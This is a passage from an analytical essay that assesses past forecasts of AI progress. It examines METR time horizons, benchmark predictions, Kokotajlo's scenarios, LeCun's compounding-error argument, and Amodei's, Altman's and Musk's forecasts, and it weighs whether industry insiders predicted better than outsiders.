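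A trend is also a poor guide to work it doesn't measure. METR asked models to design new tests of AI for its researchers to use, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues used a formula to forecast scores on three benchmarks. They used leading models' release dates to predict the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, and then converted each rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. AI Digest's readers had forecast scores on the same benchmarks a few weeks earlier.

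| Benchmark | Formula, simple set-up | Formula, best set-up | AI Digest readers | Result, end of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The formula's and the readers' forecasts were both slightly too high on SWE-bench Verified and far too low on Cybench. On RE-Bench, the readers' forecast was nearly perfect and the formula's was well below it. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. That is probably part of the explanation, since a trend fitted to older models can't include the effect of a training method that has only just appeared.

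### Todd's two errors

In early 2025, a forecaster could see that the time horizon had doubled every seven months up to 2024 and every four months since. Todd wasn't sure that the faster trend would last, and many of his forecasts were about halfway between the two. Over the 21 months from March 2025 to the end of 2026, the slower trend multiplies the time horizon by eight and the faster one by 38. Doubling every five and a half months, halfway between the two rates, multiplies it by 14, which is much nearer the slower trend's result.

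This unusually good run had a known cause, the new reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models, and there was no particular reason for it to stop working in 2025. It is often sensible to expect a good run to end, because part of it is usually luck, but here it was better to ask how long the cause would last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. At the time, time horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. The November figure was also 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not arrived, although the forecast has another year to run.

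Todd's other error was to read benchmark scores on a linear scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny. Log-odds are a better scale here. If a model solves a share *p* of the problems, its log-odds are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Going from 2% to 4% raises the log-odds by 0.71, from −3.89 to −3.18, and going from 10% to 20% raises them by a similar amount, 0.81. Going from 10% to 12%, also a gain of two percentage points, raises them by only 0.20.

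Log-odds work well because most benchmarks have a few easy problems, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones. As a model steadily improves, its score therefore rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Log-odds turn this kind of S-curve into a straight line.

For FrontierMath, extending the trend in log-odds predicted better than extending it in percentage points. The best score was about 2% in November 2024 and 40% at the end of 2025. A straight line through those two scores gives 66% for September 2026, while a straight line through their log-odds gives 88%. The actual best score was 94%.

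That calculation uses only two points, and it is easy to find a method that fits when you already know the answer. Log-odds would not have helped on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score had reached 72% by the spring of 2025 and was still only 80.9% at the end of the year. Todd says he had corrected both of his errors by then and that his forecasts have been more accurate since.

### Kokotajlo's scenarios

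Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the two most closely examined forecasts of this kind. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. OpenAI later hired him. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, according to *Introducing AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo explained his method to Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He extended existing trends in model size and then asked what "the obvious next step" would be. He expected programs that predict text to become chatbots, chatbots to write "notes to self" to reach better answers, and groups of chatbots to then check and build on one another's work. This is a fair description of reasoning models and today's teams of agents. Kokotajlo thinks he was lucky to get the exact years right.

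*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 of his predictions for 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, nine ambiguous or partly right and seven wrong, although the post's own totals contain an adding error. He was less accurate about later years, with seven of nine predictions right for 2022 but only seven of 16 for 2024. The grader spent about an hour on the task and relied mostly on intuition, and some of the predictions are as vague as "the hype is building". The result is still impressive for such a detailed story, because each added detail is another chance to be wrong.

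Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, concludes that Kokotajlo's technical forecasts mostly held up and his political and cultural ones mostly didn't, and notes that nobody can answer a political question by extending a line on a chart. Kokotajlo expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet divided into separate networks for rival political and religious groups, and neither happened as he described. He also wrongly expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024.

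Kokotajlo's success is weaker evidence for his method than it seems. People graded his essay because it looked accurate, and nobody has graded every AI scenario from 2021. If dozens of people had written scenarios, the best one would look good even if everyone had been guessing.

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a better test because so many people were following it from the start. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at the leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The AI Futures Project has graded its predictions twice. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%.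 But OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

By August the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). At 75%, developments that the scenario placed a year after publication would take 16 months. But the forecasters had also removed some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two estimates aren't fully comparable. They acknowledged that, contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects. Their largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in a public opinion survey.

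Outside graders have been roughly as favourable, though they use loose categories. *AI 2027 tracker*, from April 2026, counts 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track. Its six categories don't include "wrong", so a failed prediction can only be "behind". *Situational Awareness* (2026), a scorecard for Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name, rates three major predictions as on track, four as impossible to settle yet and one as clearly wrong, the prediction that openly available models would fall behind. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its measures, while nearly every survey predicted slower progress than occurred, so extending trends doesn't always lead to underestimates. Its boldest claims are about 2027 and remain untested.

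### LeCun's compounding errors

Yann LeCun's best-known argument against autoregressive models is a short calculation. Suppose each token has a chance *e* of taking the answer off course for good. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 0.01 and *n* is 1,000, this is about one in 23,000. Better training can reduce *e*, but a long enough answer will still almost certainly go wrong. In September 2025 LeCun still told an audience that such models are "doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

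The arithmetic is correct, so any mistake has to be in the assumptions. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three: every token has the same chance of being wrong, errors are independent, and a model can't recover from an error. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*).

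LeCun's calculation also treats every token as equally important, although most words in an answer could be different without making it wrong. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes separate error rates for a few key tokens and for the rest. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a finding that about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context, so 90 of the 1,000 tokens is a reasonable number to try. If only those 90 could spoil the answer, each with a 1% chance, the chance of success would be 40%, more than 9,000 times as high as in LeCun's calculation. This doesn't prove that real errors behave this way.

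In practice, a model's errors at different steps are not independent, but this doesn't always help the model. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 and four other models repetitive tasks, such as adding long numbers, without tools. They drew 19 curves of accuracy against length, and the assumption of independent errors fitted none of them. Accuracy collapsed faster than LeCun's formula predicts, at lengths between 7 and 344 steps depending on the model and the task, so he was too optimistic about long, exact work done without outside help.

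Sinha and colleagues found that a model's earlier mistakes can cause later ones. They gave models a list of words with a number for each and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. When the researchers inserted mistakes earlier in the conversation, ordinary models made more mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but reasoning models did not. Without writing out its reasoning, DeepSeek's ordinary model couldn't manage four steps in one go, while its reasoning model R1 managed more than 100 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

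The most important assumption is that a model can't recover from an error. Voting is a simple way to correct errors. If three copies of a model each have an independent 1% chance of getting a step wrong, the majority is wrong only 0.03% of the time, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 74%. With five copies, it rises to 99%. Real copies share some of their mistakes, so voting helps them less. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used voting to solve the 20-disc Tower of Hanoi.

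Proof-checking software is a stronger form of correction because it rejects every faulty step, and the model can try again. Williams reported that the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge and Claude produced in November runs to 17 million lines. Without correction, a model would have to average fewer than one error per 25 million lines to have even a 50% chance of getting them all right. Some tasks also let a model undo its mistakes. According to *Hurtling through 2026*, Claude Opus 4.7 completed *Pokémon Red* in May after about 112,000 steps, and it could make many wrong turns because a player can walk back.

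The philosopher Toby Ord tested a similar idea on METR's data. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he found that a constant chance of failure per minute fitted the results reasonably well. He changed his mind in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton analysed the data with a more flexible curve. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that the chance of failure per minute falls as a task continues. For a model that completes one-hour tasks half the time, the constant rate predicts success on 0.1% of ten-hour tasks, while Hamilton's curve predicts about 6%. On six-minute tasks, the constant rate predicts 93% success and Hamilton's curve 84%.

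This result shows that LeCun's formula is unreliable for predicting how models perform on long tasks. It doesn't prove that models correct their mistakes, because a mixture of easy and impossible tasks would produce the same curve. Most of the attempts that hadn't failed in the first hour would be at the easy tasks.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a more careful version of the argument, which sets a ceiling on how reliable any model can be on a given task. But it measures errors in a way that never lets later tokens undo an earlier mistake. That is reasonable if every token is part of the final product, but it doesn't fit a reasoning model, which can make a mistake in its working, correct it and still give the right answer.

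LeCun also argued from principle in the 2024 interview that a language model can't think harder about a harder question, because it does a fixed amount of computing for each token. He expected developers to build systems that plan before they answer, with designs "extremely different" from autoregressive models. OpenAI's o1, released six months later, did think before answering, but it was an autoregressive model that had learned to write more tokens when a problem was hard. LeCun had identified a real weakness and correctly predicted that developers would soon fix it, but he was wrong about how.

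### Models without experience of the world

Several failed predictions came from the argument that language models lack grounding, meaning a connection between words and the things they refer to. LeCun's version is that writers leave out what everyone already knows from seeing and touching things, so a model trained on text will fail at questions that depend on that knowledge.

The last step is wrong because writers leave out the obvious fact but constantly describe its consequences. LeCun's interviewer, Lex Fridman, gave the example of jokes about someone who knocks over a cup. None explains gravity, but a reader of enough such jokes could work out that cups fall and break. Questions in words are usually about this kind of consequence, which is why models could answer LeCun's question about the object on the table.

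The argument has held up better on tasks that require seeing or moving. METR (2026) reported in January that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software work. For making coffee in the real world, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about two minutes. LeCun said in the interview that no one could put into words how to stand up from a chair. These results support him on that point, but they may also reflect weak image processing and limited training on such tasks, which developers can improve without changing the basic design.

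Bender and Koller can still hold that models succeed at the tasks in their paper without understanding anything. They may be right, but that doesn't help a forecaster predict which task a model will fail at next.

### Failures that vanished and failures that persisted

A failure in one model is weak evidence about the next, but some types of failure have persisted through every new model since GPT-2.

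| Failure | Standing in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Simple sums and keeping track of objects | Gone in ordinary use |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar rules | Nearly gone on the tests that exist |
| Getting lost in a long video game | Gone for *Pokémon*, after months of play at first |
| Invented facts | Less common, still a problem |
| Uneven reliability from one task to another | Still a problem |
| Poor judgement in open-ended work | Still a problem |

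Most of the failures that disappeared were on tasks where a computer can check the answer, so developers could train on millions of examples. Invented facts are harder to train away because there is often no way to check a plausible sentence about a little-known person. Scoring can also make the problem worse. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model that guesses and is right 20% of the time will outscore one that always answers "I don't know". A penalty of more than a quarter of a point for wrong answers would reverse this.

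The clearest 2026 example is the 19 false reports about curl that Daniel Stenberg received from Anthropic. They show that very capable models still make confident claims about things that don't exist, though they don't establish how often this happens in general.

The evidence for uneven reliability is broader. OpenAI reported in November that its agents succeeded at 79% of the research tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to customers. Hong found that models working on Epoch AI's own tasks tended to stick with their first attempt, had trouble identifying the most important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

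One of LeCun's predictions in the 2024 interview has held up fairly well. He said developers could train a model to handle perhaps 80% of what people ask, but the remaining questions were too varied to cover. *The Architecture of Errors* cites a catalogue of mistakes by 83 models in which a few common types account for most failures and the rest are spread across many rare types. Developers can fix the common types one by one, so a critic's published examples soon stop working, but critics can still find new examples among the rare types. LeCun was wrong that a model would produce "complete nonsense" on anything unlike its training data, as the new mathematical proofs show.

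A critic can learn more from how long a type of error has lasted than from how silly it looks. GPT-2's failure to count cookies was mostly gone in the next model, while people have complained about invented facts since 2019. Marcus correctly predicted that 2024 would bring no robust solution to invented facts, and the same prediction has been right each year since. This approach would have failed for mathematics, where models made errors for years and then improved very quickly, so even a long-lasting failure is a good guide only to the next year or so.

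### Hands-on testing

People who try a model themselves can find abilities that no benchmark measures, but what they find depends heavily on how they run it. Pimpale and colleagues used a simple set-up and got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. Another group had got 62% from the same model with a more elaborate set-up. A tester who used only the simple set-up would have thought the model failed at most of these problems.

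The other common mistake is to judge a model by its best answers, as Bubeck did with GPT-4, or by its worst, as Arkoudas did. Caplan's second test was much better because it used a new exam and compared the model's marks with students' marks. Testers have also been good at identifying weaknesses that developers then work on. The best examples are Bubeck's list for GPT-4 and Terence Tao's comments on o1, and both men expected improvement.

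Careful testing by hand can also correct a misleading benchmark. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch AI's combined index, but when Hong's team graded their work by hand, Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable. An expert could get a sense of GPT-3 in an afternoon, but this kind of testing is becoming harder to do on release day because a single test can take days when a model works that long on one project.

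### Comparison with past hype

Caplan's rule that at least 95% of new technologies disappoint is a reasonable starting point, but he gave too little weight to the evidence that followed. A 5% chance of success is odds of 1 to 19. Suppose a technology that will succeed is ten times as likely as one that won't to produce a striking early result. One such result raises the chance of success to 34%, and a second independent one to 84%. The numbers are invented, but they show that a sceptic with a sound base rate should still change their mind quickly when the evidence is strong.

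It is also unclear which past cases to compare a new model with. New technologies in general suggest disappointment, earlier waves of AI suggest a boom and then a collapse, and earlier language models suggest that the next one will be better. The last comparison has predicted best so far. Even Kokotajlo went wrong by expecting an ordinary hype cycle. He predicted that enthusiasm would fade in 2024 because the hopes of the previous two years would not have come true, and that chatbots would gain users more slowly.

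Comparing new models with past hype has worked better for predictions about the economy and for the most extreme promises. It would have led people to doubt, correctly, that radiologists would soon be unnecessary, that AI would be smarter than any one person by the end of 2025, and that GDP would change much by now. But there are only a handful of cases on either side, and people remember the dramatic ones.

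### The five kinds compared

No one has yet compared these kinds of reasoning on a common set of questions, so the table is a judgement based on the cases above.

| Reasoning | Typical error | Useful when | How much evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extending trends | Expecting fast progress to fade; misreading the scale; assuming that the measure covers all work | There are several years of data, the measure is close to the question and the cause of progress is still at work | Two Kokotajlo scenarios, Todd's forecasts and a few formulas, all from the same period |
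| Argument from principle | One unstated or unrealistic assumption | It names a task in advance and others can test each assumption | About half a dozen famous arguments, chosen mostly because people quote them |
| Observed failures | Treating one model's fault as a limit on all later models | The failure has survived several generations and the forecast is for the next year | Many examples, but a large share come from Marcus |
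| Hands-on testing | Judging by the best or worst answers, or from a poor set-up | The tasks are new, the tester makes many attempts and the question is about the current model | Many informal tests, few with a proper comparison |
| Past hype | Comparing with the wrong cases and missing the exception | The question is about economic change or an extreme promise | A handful of cases |

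## Did people inside AI companies predict better than outsiders?

Leaders of AI companies have mostly been right about where the technology was heading, but they have tended to overestimate how fast it would get there. Three of the five forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger has settled came from company leaders, and the website marks all three as missed. The one success is a bet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an outsider, on the Mathematical Olympiad. But "missed" covers both forecasts that came true some months late and forecasts that are still nowhere near coming true.

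### What each position offers

Staff at AI companies can try models before release and see internal figures. Throughout 2025, for example, Anthropic's staff could track how much of the company's code Claude was writing, while outsiders relied on rumours and interviews. This access should help most with forecasts about the next few months, because most models become public soon after staff first try them. Staff also have this access only at their own company. When Yann LeCun said in January 2023 that OpenAI was not particularly advanced, he was a senior insider at Meta but knew no more about GPT-4 than an outside academic did.

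Academics can criticise a company's claims without risking their jobs, but they usually have to judge a model from its public version. Scholars outside AI can tell good answers from bad ones in their own subjects. Terence Tao's comments on o1 were useful because he knows what a mediocre graduate student's mathematics looks like. That knowledge helps less with predicting what the next training method will fix, and Tao expected the FrontierMath problems to remain difficult for AI longer than they did.

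Independent critics have no employer to please, but many of their readers subscribe because they like the critic's view. Founders of rival companies have products to sell.

### Amodei's 90%

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He added that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether the design was secure.

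He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it, and whether he was right depends on both. The main estimate for Anthropic in October 2025 comes from Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which drew on public remarks and conversations with staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an official figure for May 2026. For programmers in general, Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* of code on GitHub.

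| What to count | Share written by AI | When did it reach 90%? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All code everywhere | About 29% of Python functions in the United States, in a study from January 2026 | Not by then |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase | About 50% in October 2025; over 80% in May 2026 | Mid-2026 at the earliest, on the published figures |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that staff run once | Closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025; later 90% or more, according to its leaders | Between late 2025 and mid-2026 |
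| Merged code in some Anthropic teams | About 90% in October 2025 | About a month after the deadline, or earlier |

The second row is closest to what programmers usually mean by the amount of code they write. By that measure Amodei missed his deadline, even if he meant only his own company. The May 2026 figure may be slightly too low, because Anthropic can't trace every line and because other software generated some of the lines it doesn't credit to Claude.

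The Information asked Claude itself to grade the forecast for all code in the autumn of 2025, and Claude gave it an "F". It estimated that AI wrote 20–25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but the GitHub study supports the same conclusion.

Amodei was much more accurate about the direction of change. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before the release of Claude Code, its programming agent, in February 2025. Fifteen months later the share was over 80%. A prediction in March 2025 that AI would be writing 20% of Anthropic's code a year later would have sounded more sensible than Amodei's but been less accurate.

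Redwood Research interprets his words as giving about a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months, which makes his Brier score 0.42. It was more troubled by what he said afterwards. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and journalists reported that answer. When Benioff asked again, he said it was true "on many teams".

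The share of code is also a poor measure of how much faster people work. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. But the median researcher in an internal poll estimated a fourfold gain in output, and Anthropic thought even that was probably too high. According to METR (2026), the company put the overall gain in its research and development at "well short of" double.

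METR suggests some reasons for the gap. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing, and it may write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Projects also involve other work, so if programming takes half the time and AI makes it four times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.6 times as fast. A sceptic could therefore have been right in 2025 about the economic effect of AI-written code but wrong about how much of it there would be.

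### Altman's agents and Musk's genius

In January 2025, Altman wrote in *Reflections* that "we may see the first AI agents" working in companies that year, with a real effect on those companies' output. A year later, Newport concluded in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* that this hadn't happened. Agents were good at programming, but there was nothing comparable for other kinds of work. In one of Newport's examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose an item from a menu on a property website.

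Newport's assessment is fair about office work in general, but it understates what happened in software. He treats Claude Code as an achievement of earlier years that made Altman's forecast look reasonable. In fact, it came out the month after the forecast, and by October it and similar tools were writing about half of Anthropic's merged code. Altman wrote only about "the first" agents, so changes in one industry are enough to make him right, unless he meant companies in general. If his "may" is read as a probability of about 50%, his Brier score is about 0.25 whether he was right or wrong, so the forecast is very little evidence about his judgement.

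Elon Musk made a bolder forecast in April 2024, when he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" (Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). In the same interview he said "within two years" (BusinessLIVE, 2024), which could extend the deadline to April 2026. The forecast was wrong by either date. In April 2026 no model could do everything a capable employee can, let alone everything the smartest person alive can.

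On 31 August 2026 Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus called this the old forecast with a new date, although the new one leaves out physical work. The first deadline was about 21 months away when Musk announced it and the second was 16 months away, even though he made the forecasts 29 months apart. A forecaster who keeps a deadline about a year and a half ahead will probably be right eventually if the technology keeps improving, but nobody could have used these forecasts to plan anything.

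If every late forecast is excused as an error of timing, no forecast can be refuted, because an event that hasn't happened can always happen later. One remedy is to compare how long something took with how long the forecaster expected it to take. A grader could decide in advance that a forecast off by more than a factor of three counts as wrong. Amodei expected three to six months, with a midpoint of four and a half. AI's share of merged code at Anthropic was 80% or more after 14 months and had not clearly reached 90%, so he was off by a factor of at least three. On the broader count that includes scripts, he may have been off by less than a factor of two. It is too early to calculate this factor for Musk's forecast.

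### The research intern

OpenAI's forecast about its own research has held up best. In October 2025 Altman said the company was aiming for an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. He also said "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

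On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal, an AI research intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That figure measures how long agents run, not how much they get done. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that it also doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace.

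The success rates are more informative. In the six months before the announcement, people had to step in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

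Whether that matches an intern's ability depends on what one expects of interns, who also need a lot of help. Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information before the announcement that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. Outside OpenAI, Kinniment and colleagues found that the best models could finish software tasks that take a person about a week, which supports the "few days" in OpenAI's definition. Their tasks are tidier than OpenAI's daily work, which may explain why the company's own figures look worse.

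OpenAI therefore met the goal on a reasonable reading, but this is a weaker test of foresight than it looks. OpenAI wrote the definition, and a language model graded its agents' work. The company could also affect the outcome by spending more on agents and telling its researchers to use them. Amodei had some of the same control over what share of Anthropic's code Claude writes, but he still missed the date he had predicted.

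### Interests on both sides

High expectations help AI companies raise money, hire researchers and sign customers. Marcus says Musk's missed forecasts all err in the direction that raises his share price. Warnings can do the same, because saying a product might be dangerous implies that it is powerful. Nolan (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, then worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares to the public, was publishing evidence of its rapid progress while urging an industry-wide pause. Anthropic's essay said only that the world should have the option of a pause, and that Anthropic would expect to join one if its rivals verifiably did too.

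Company leaders may sincerely believe their forecasts even though they have money at stake. They have committed enormous sums to computing on the assumption that models will keep improving, and people who privately expected a plateau would be unlikely to do that. They also don't always overestimate progress. Altman told an interviewer in September 2026 that a year earlier he had not thought OpenAI was on a short path to superintelligence.

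The format of a statement seems to matter as much as who makes it. Amodei said "absolutely true" on stage. Eight months later, Anthropic gave a lower figure in writing, explained how it differed from the one its leaders had been quoting, and warned that counting lines of code exaggerates productivity. Redwood Research, which is harshly critical of Amodei's spoken remarks, says it believes specific claims in Anthropic's system cards because more people check them. Most of the insiders' worst misses come from interviews, so a fair comparison with outsiders would use statements made in the same format.

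LeCun has the clearest financial interest on the sceptical side. By June 2026 he had raised $1 billion for his own company, which competes with xAI and other AI companies for investors and staff. That month he called Musk's xAI "kind of a failure" and predicted a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raised their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). Critics with newsletters have a smaller financial interest, because they may lose subscribers if they admit that the other side was right.

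### Did opinions change with jobs?

Three well-known people have changed jobs since 2022, and none of them clearly changed their statements with the move. If interests shape what experts say, we would expect such changes.

LeCun spent 12 years at Meta, according to Dina, and told Mark Zuckerberg in November 2025 that he was leaving. He had publicly criticised language models since at least 2020, while Meta was spending heavily on them, so he was arguing against his employer's interest. He held this opinion before he started his new company, though the company may make it harder for him to change his mind. His remarks about a bubble are newer, so it makes sense to discount them more than his technical argument.

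While he worked for Google, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that machines smarter than people were a long way off, which did nothing to promote the company's products. In the spring of 2023, he said he now expected them sooner and had left Google so that he could talk freely about the dangers. Leaving may have changed what he was willing to say in public, but he said he had changed his mind because of the models.

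Scott Aaronson defended ChatGPT against Noam Chomsky while working at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, on leave from his university, as one might expect of an employee. But his views changed most in September 2026, two years after he left, when he moved further towards the view that AI will transform everything.

Three famous cases can't settle the question, especially since LeCun and Hinton left partly because of what they already believed. A better test would include everyone who moved between companies and universities in, say, 2022 to 2025. Readers who didn't know the dates or employers would rate statements these people made before and after they moved. The test would also need a comparison group of people who didn't move, because nearly everyone became more impressed by AI in those years.

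In the first results from its LEAP panel, published in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. This suggests that working in industry doesn't by itself make people much more optimistic. But it doesn't show who was more accurate, and "industry" is much broader than the few companies that build the leading models. In Todd's comparison, the leaders of those companies were slightly too optimistic, while the other groups were too cautious.

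### Position or reasoning?

Even if insiders did predict better, their jobs might not be the reason. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and a group of colleagues at OpenAI were among the first to recognise, in 2019 and 2020, that models improve steadily with more computing power and data. That group later founded Anthropic, so its leaders believed in scaling before they had a company to promote, and they have hired people who agree with them. Insiders also extend trends more often than outsiders do, and extending trends has been the most successful way to predict what models will be able to do.

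It helps to look at people whose position and reasoning don't go together in the usual way.

| | Mostly extended trends | Mostly argued from principle or from models' failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inside an AI company | Amodei: right direction, too early | LeCun at Meta: wrong about several limits |
| Outside | Gwern Branwen, and Daniel Kokotajlo in 2021: largely right. Todd: right direction, too late | Emily Bender and Alexander Koller: wrong about arithmetic. Marcus: wrong about scaling, better on reliability |

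The people on the left of the table predicted capabilities better than the people on the right, whether or not they worked for a company. Branwen and Kokotajlo had no access to unreleased models when they made their best forecasts, while LeCun predicted poorly despite having access to Meta's models. This suggests that how people reason matters more than where they work. But the table covers only a handful of people, who are well known partly because of how their predictions turned out, so it is only a reason to collect better data.

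Survivorship bias also affects this comparison, because the leaders of successful AI companies are, almost by definition, people whose optimism about AI has proved correct so far. If scaling had stopped working in 2021, Anthropic would probably be a small company or a defunct one, and few people would care what its founders had predicted. Researchers who built their careers on methods that failed get less attention for their predictions.

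Fast progress improves the scores of all optimists, including those who can't tell which advances will come. Suppose an optimist gives each of ten possible advances an 80% chance of happening within two years, and a sceptic gives each a 20% chance. If eight happen, the optimist's average Brier score is 0.16 and the sceptic's is 0.52 (lower is better). If only two happen, the scores are reversed. Neither forecaster has shown any ability to tell which advances will happen, because each gave all ten the same chance. Most years since 2019 have been like the first case, with fast progress.

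If progress had slowed, some of the same people would have looked foolish. Amodei said in March 2025 that he was 70–80% confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years, and he joked that people would laugh at him for the next ten years if he was wrong. If progress had stopped that spring, his forecast would have been on course for a Brier score of 0.49 to 0.64, and Marcus's essay about a wall would be famous for its foresight. Anthropic's June 2026 essay describes how progress could still stall, through shortages of chips or electricity, or because more computing power and data turn out not to produce good research judgement, though the company considers this unlikely.

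Driverless cars provide some evidence about predictions made when progress is slow. Musk has been predicting them for about a decade and has repeatedly been too optimistic, despite having full access to Tesla's data. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was more cautious and more accurate.

Predicting the order in which abilities arrive is a better test of insight than predicting the overall pace, because general optimism doesn't help with it. In a later interview with Patel, Amodei said that progress had gone roughly as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That is a wide margin, since at the rates METR has measured, the length of task a model can complete grows between 11-fold and 64-fold in two years. He also said he wasn't sure he would have predicted that models would advance furthest in programming. Marcus, who was badly wrong about the pace, wrote in February 2025 that the new reasoning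 models would do best where a computer can check the answer.

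## How much weight should an expert's record carry?

Gary Marcus's record is mixed, and a reader who can't check his next claim has to decide how much it should count. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, examined the general problem, in which a novice hears two experts disagree about something the novice can't judge. He listed five kinds of evidence the novice can use:

- the arguments each expert gives;
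- how many other experts agree with each side;
- what qualified people think of the two experts, including their degrees and posts;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their past records.

Goldman thought that past records might be the best of the five kinds of evidence. Counting an expert's supporters can mislead. He used Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to show that a second expert's agreement adds nothing if the second would be just as likely to agree whether the first was right or wrong. Ten researchers who repeat Yann LeCun's argument about compounding errors without checking its assumptions therefore add no evidence beyond LeCun's own judgement.

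Experts' interests are easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies did. In AI, though, leading figures on both sides have something to gain.

Goldman argues that non-experts can grade an expert's record because claims become easier to check with time. Today it takes an astronomer to say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, it took a specialist in 2022 to argue about whether a language model could prove an important new theorem, and now anyone can read that one has done so. Some grading still takes expertise, such as deciding whether o3 was the kind of system François Chollet had in mind.

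### Fame and single theories

The psychologist Philip Tetlock did the best-known study of experts' records. He followed 284 experts on politics and economics for about 20 years and collected more than 82,000 predictions, according to WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*. He and Dan Gardner wrote in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011) that the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than always predicting more of the same.

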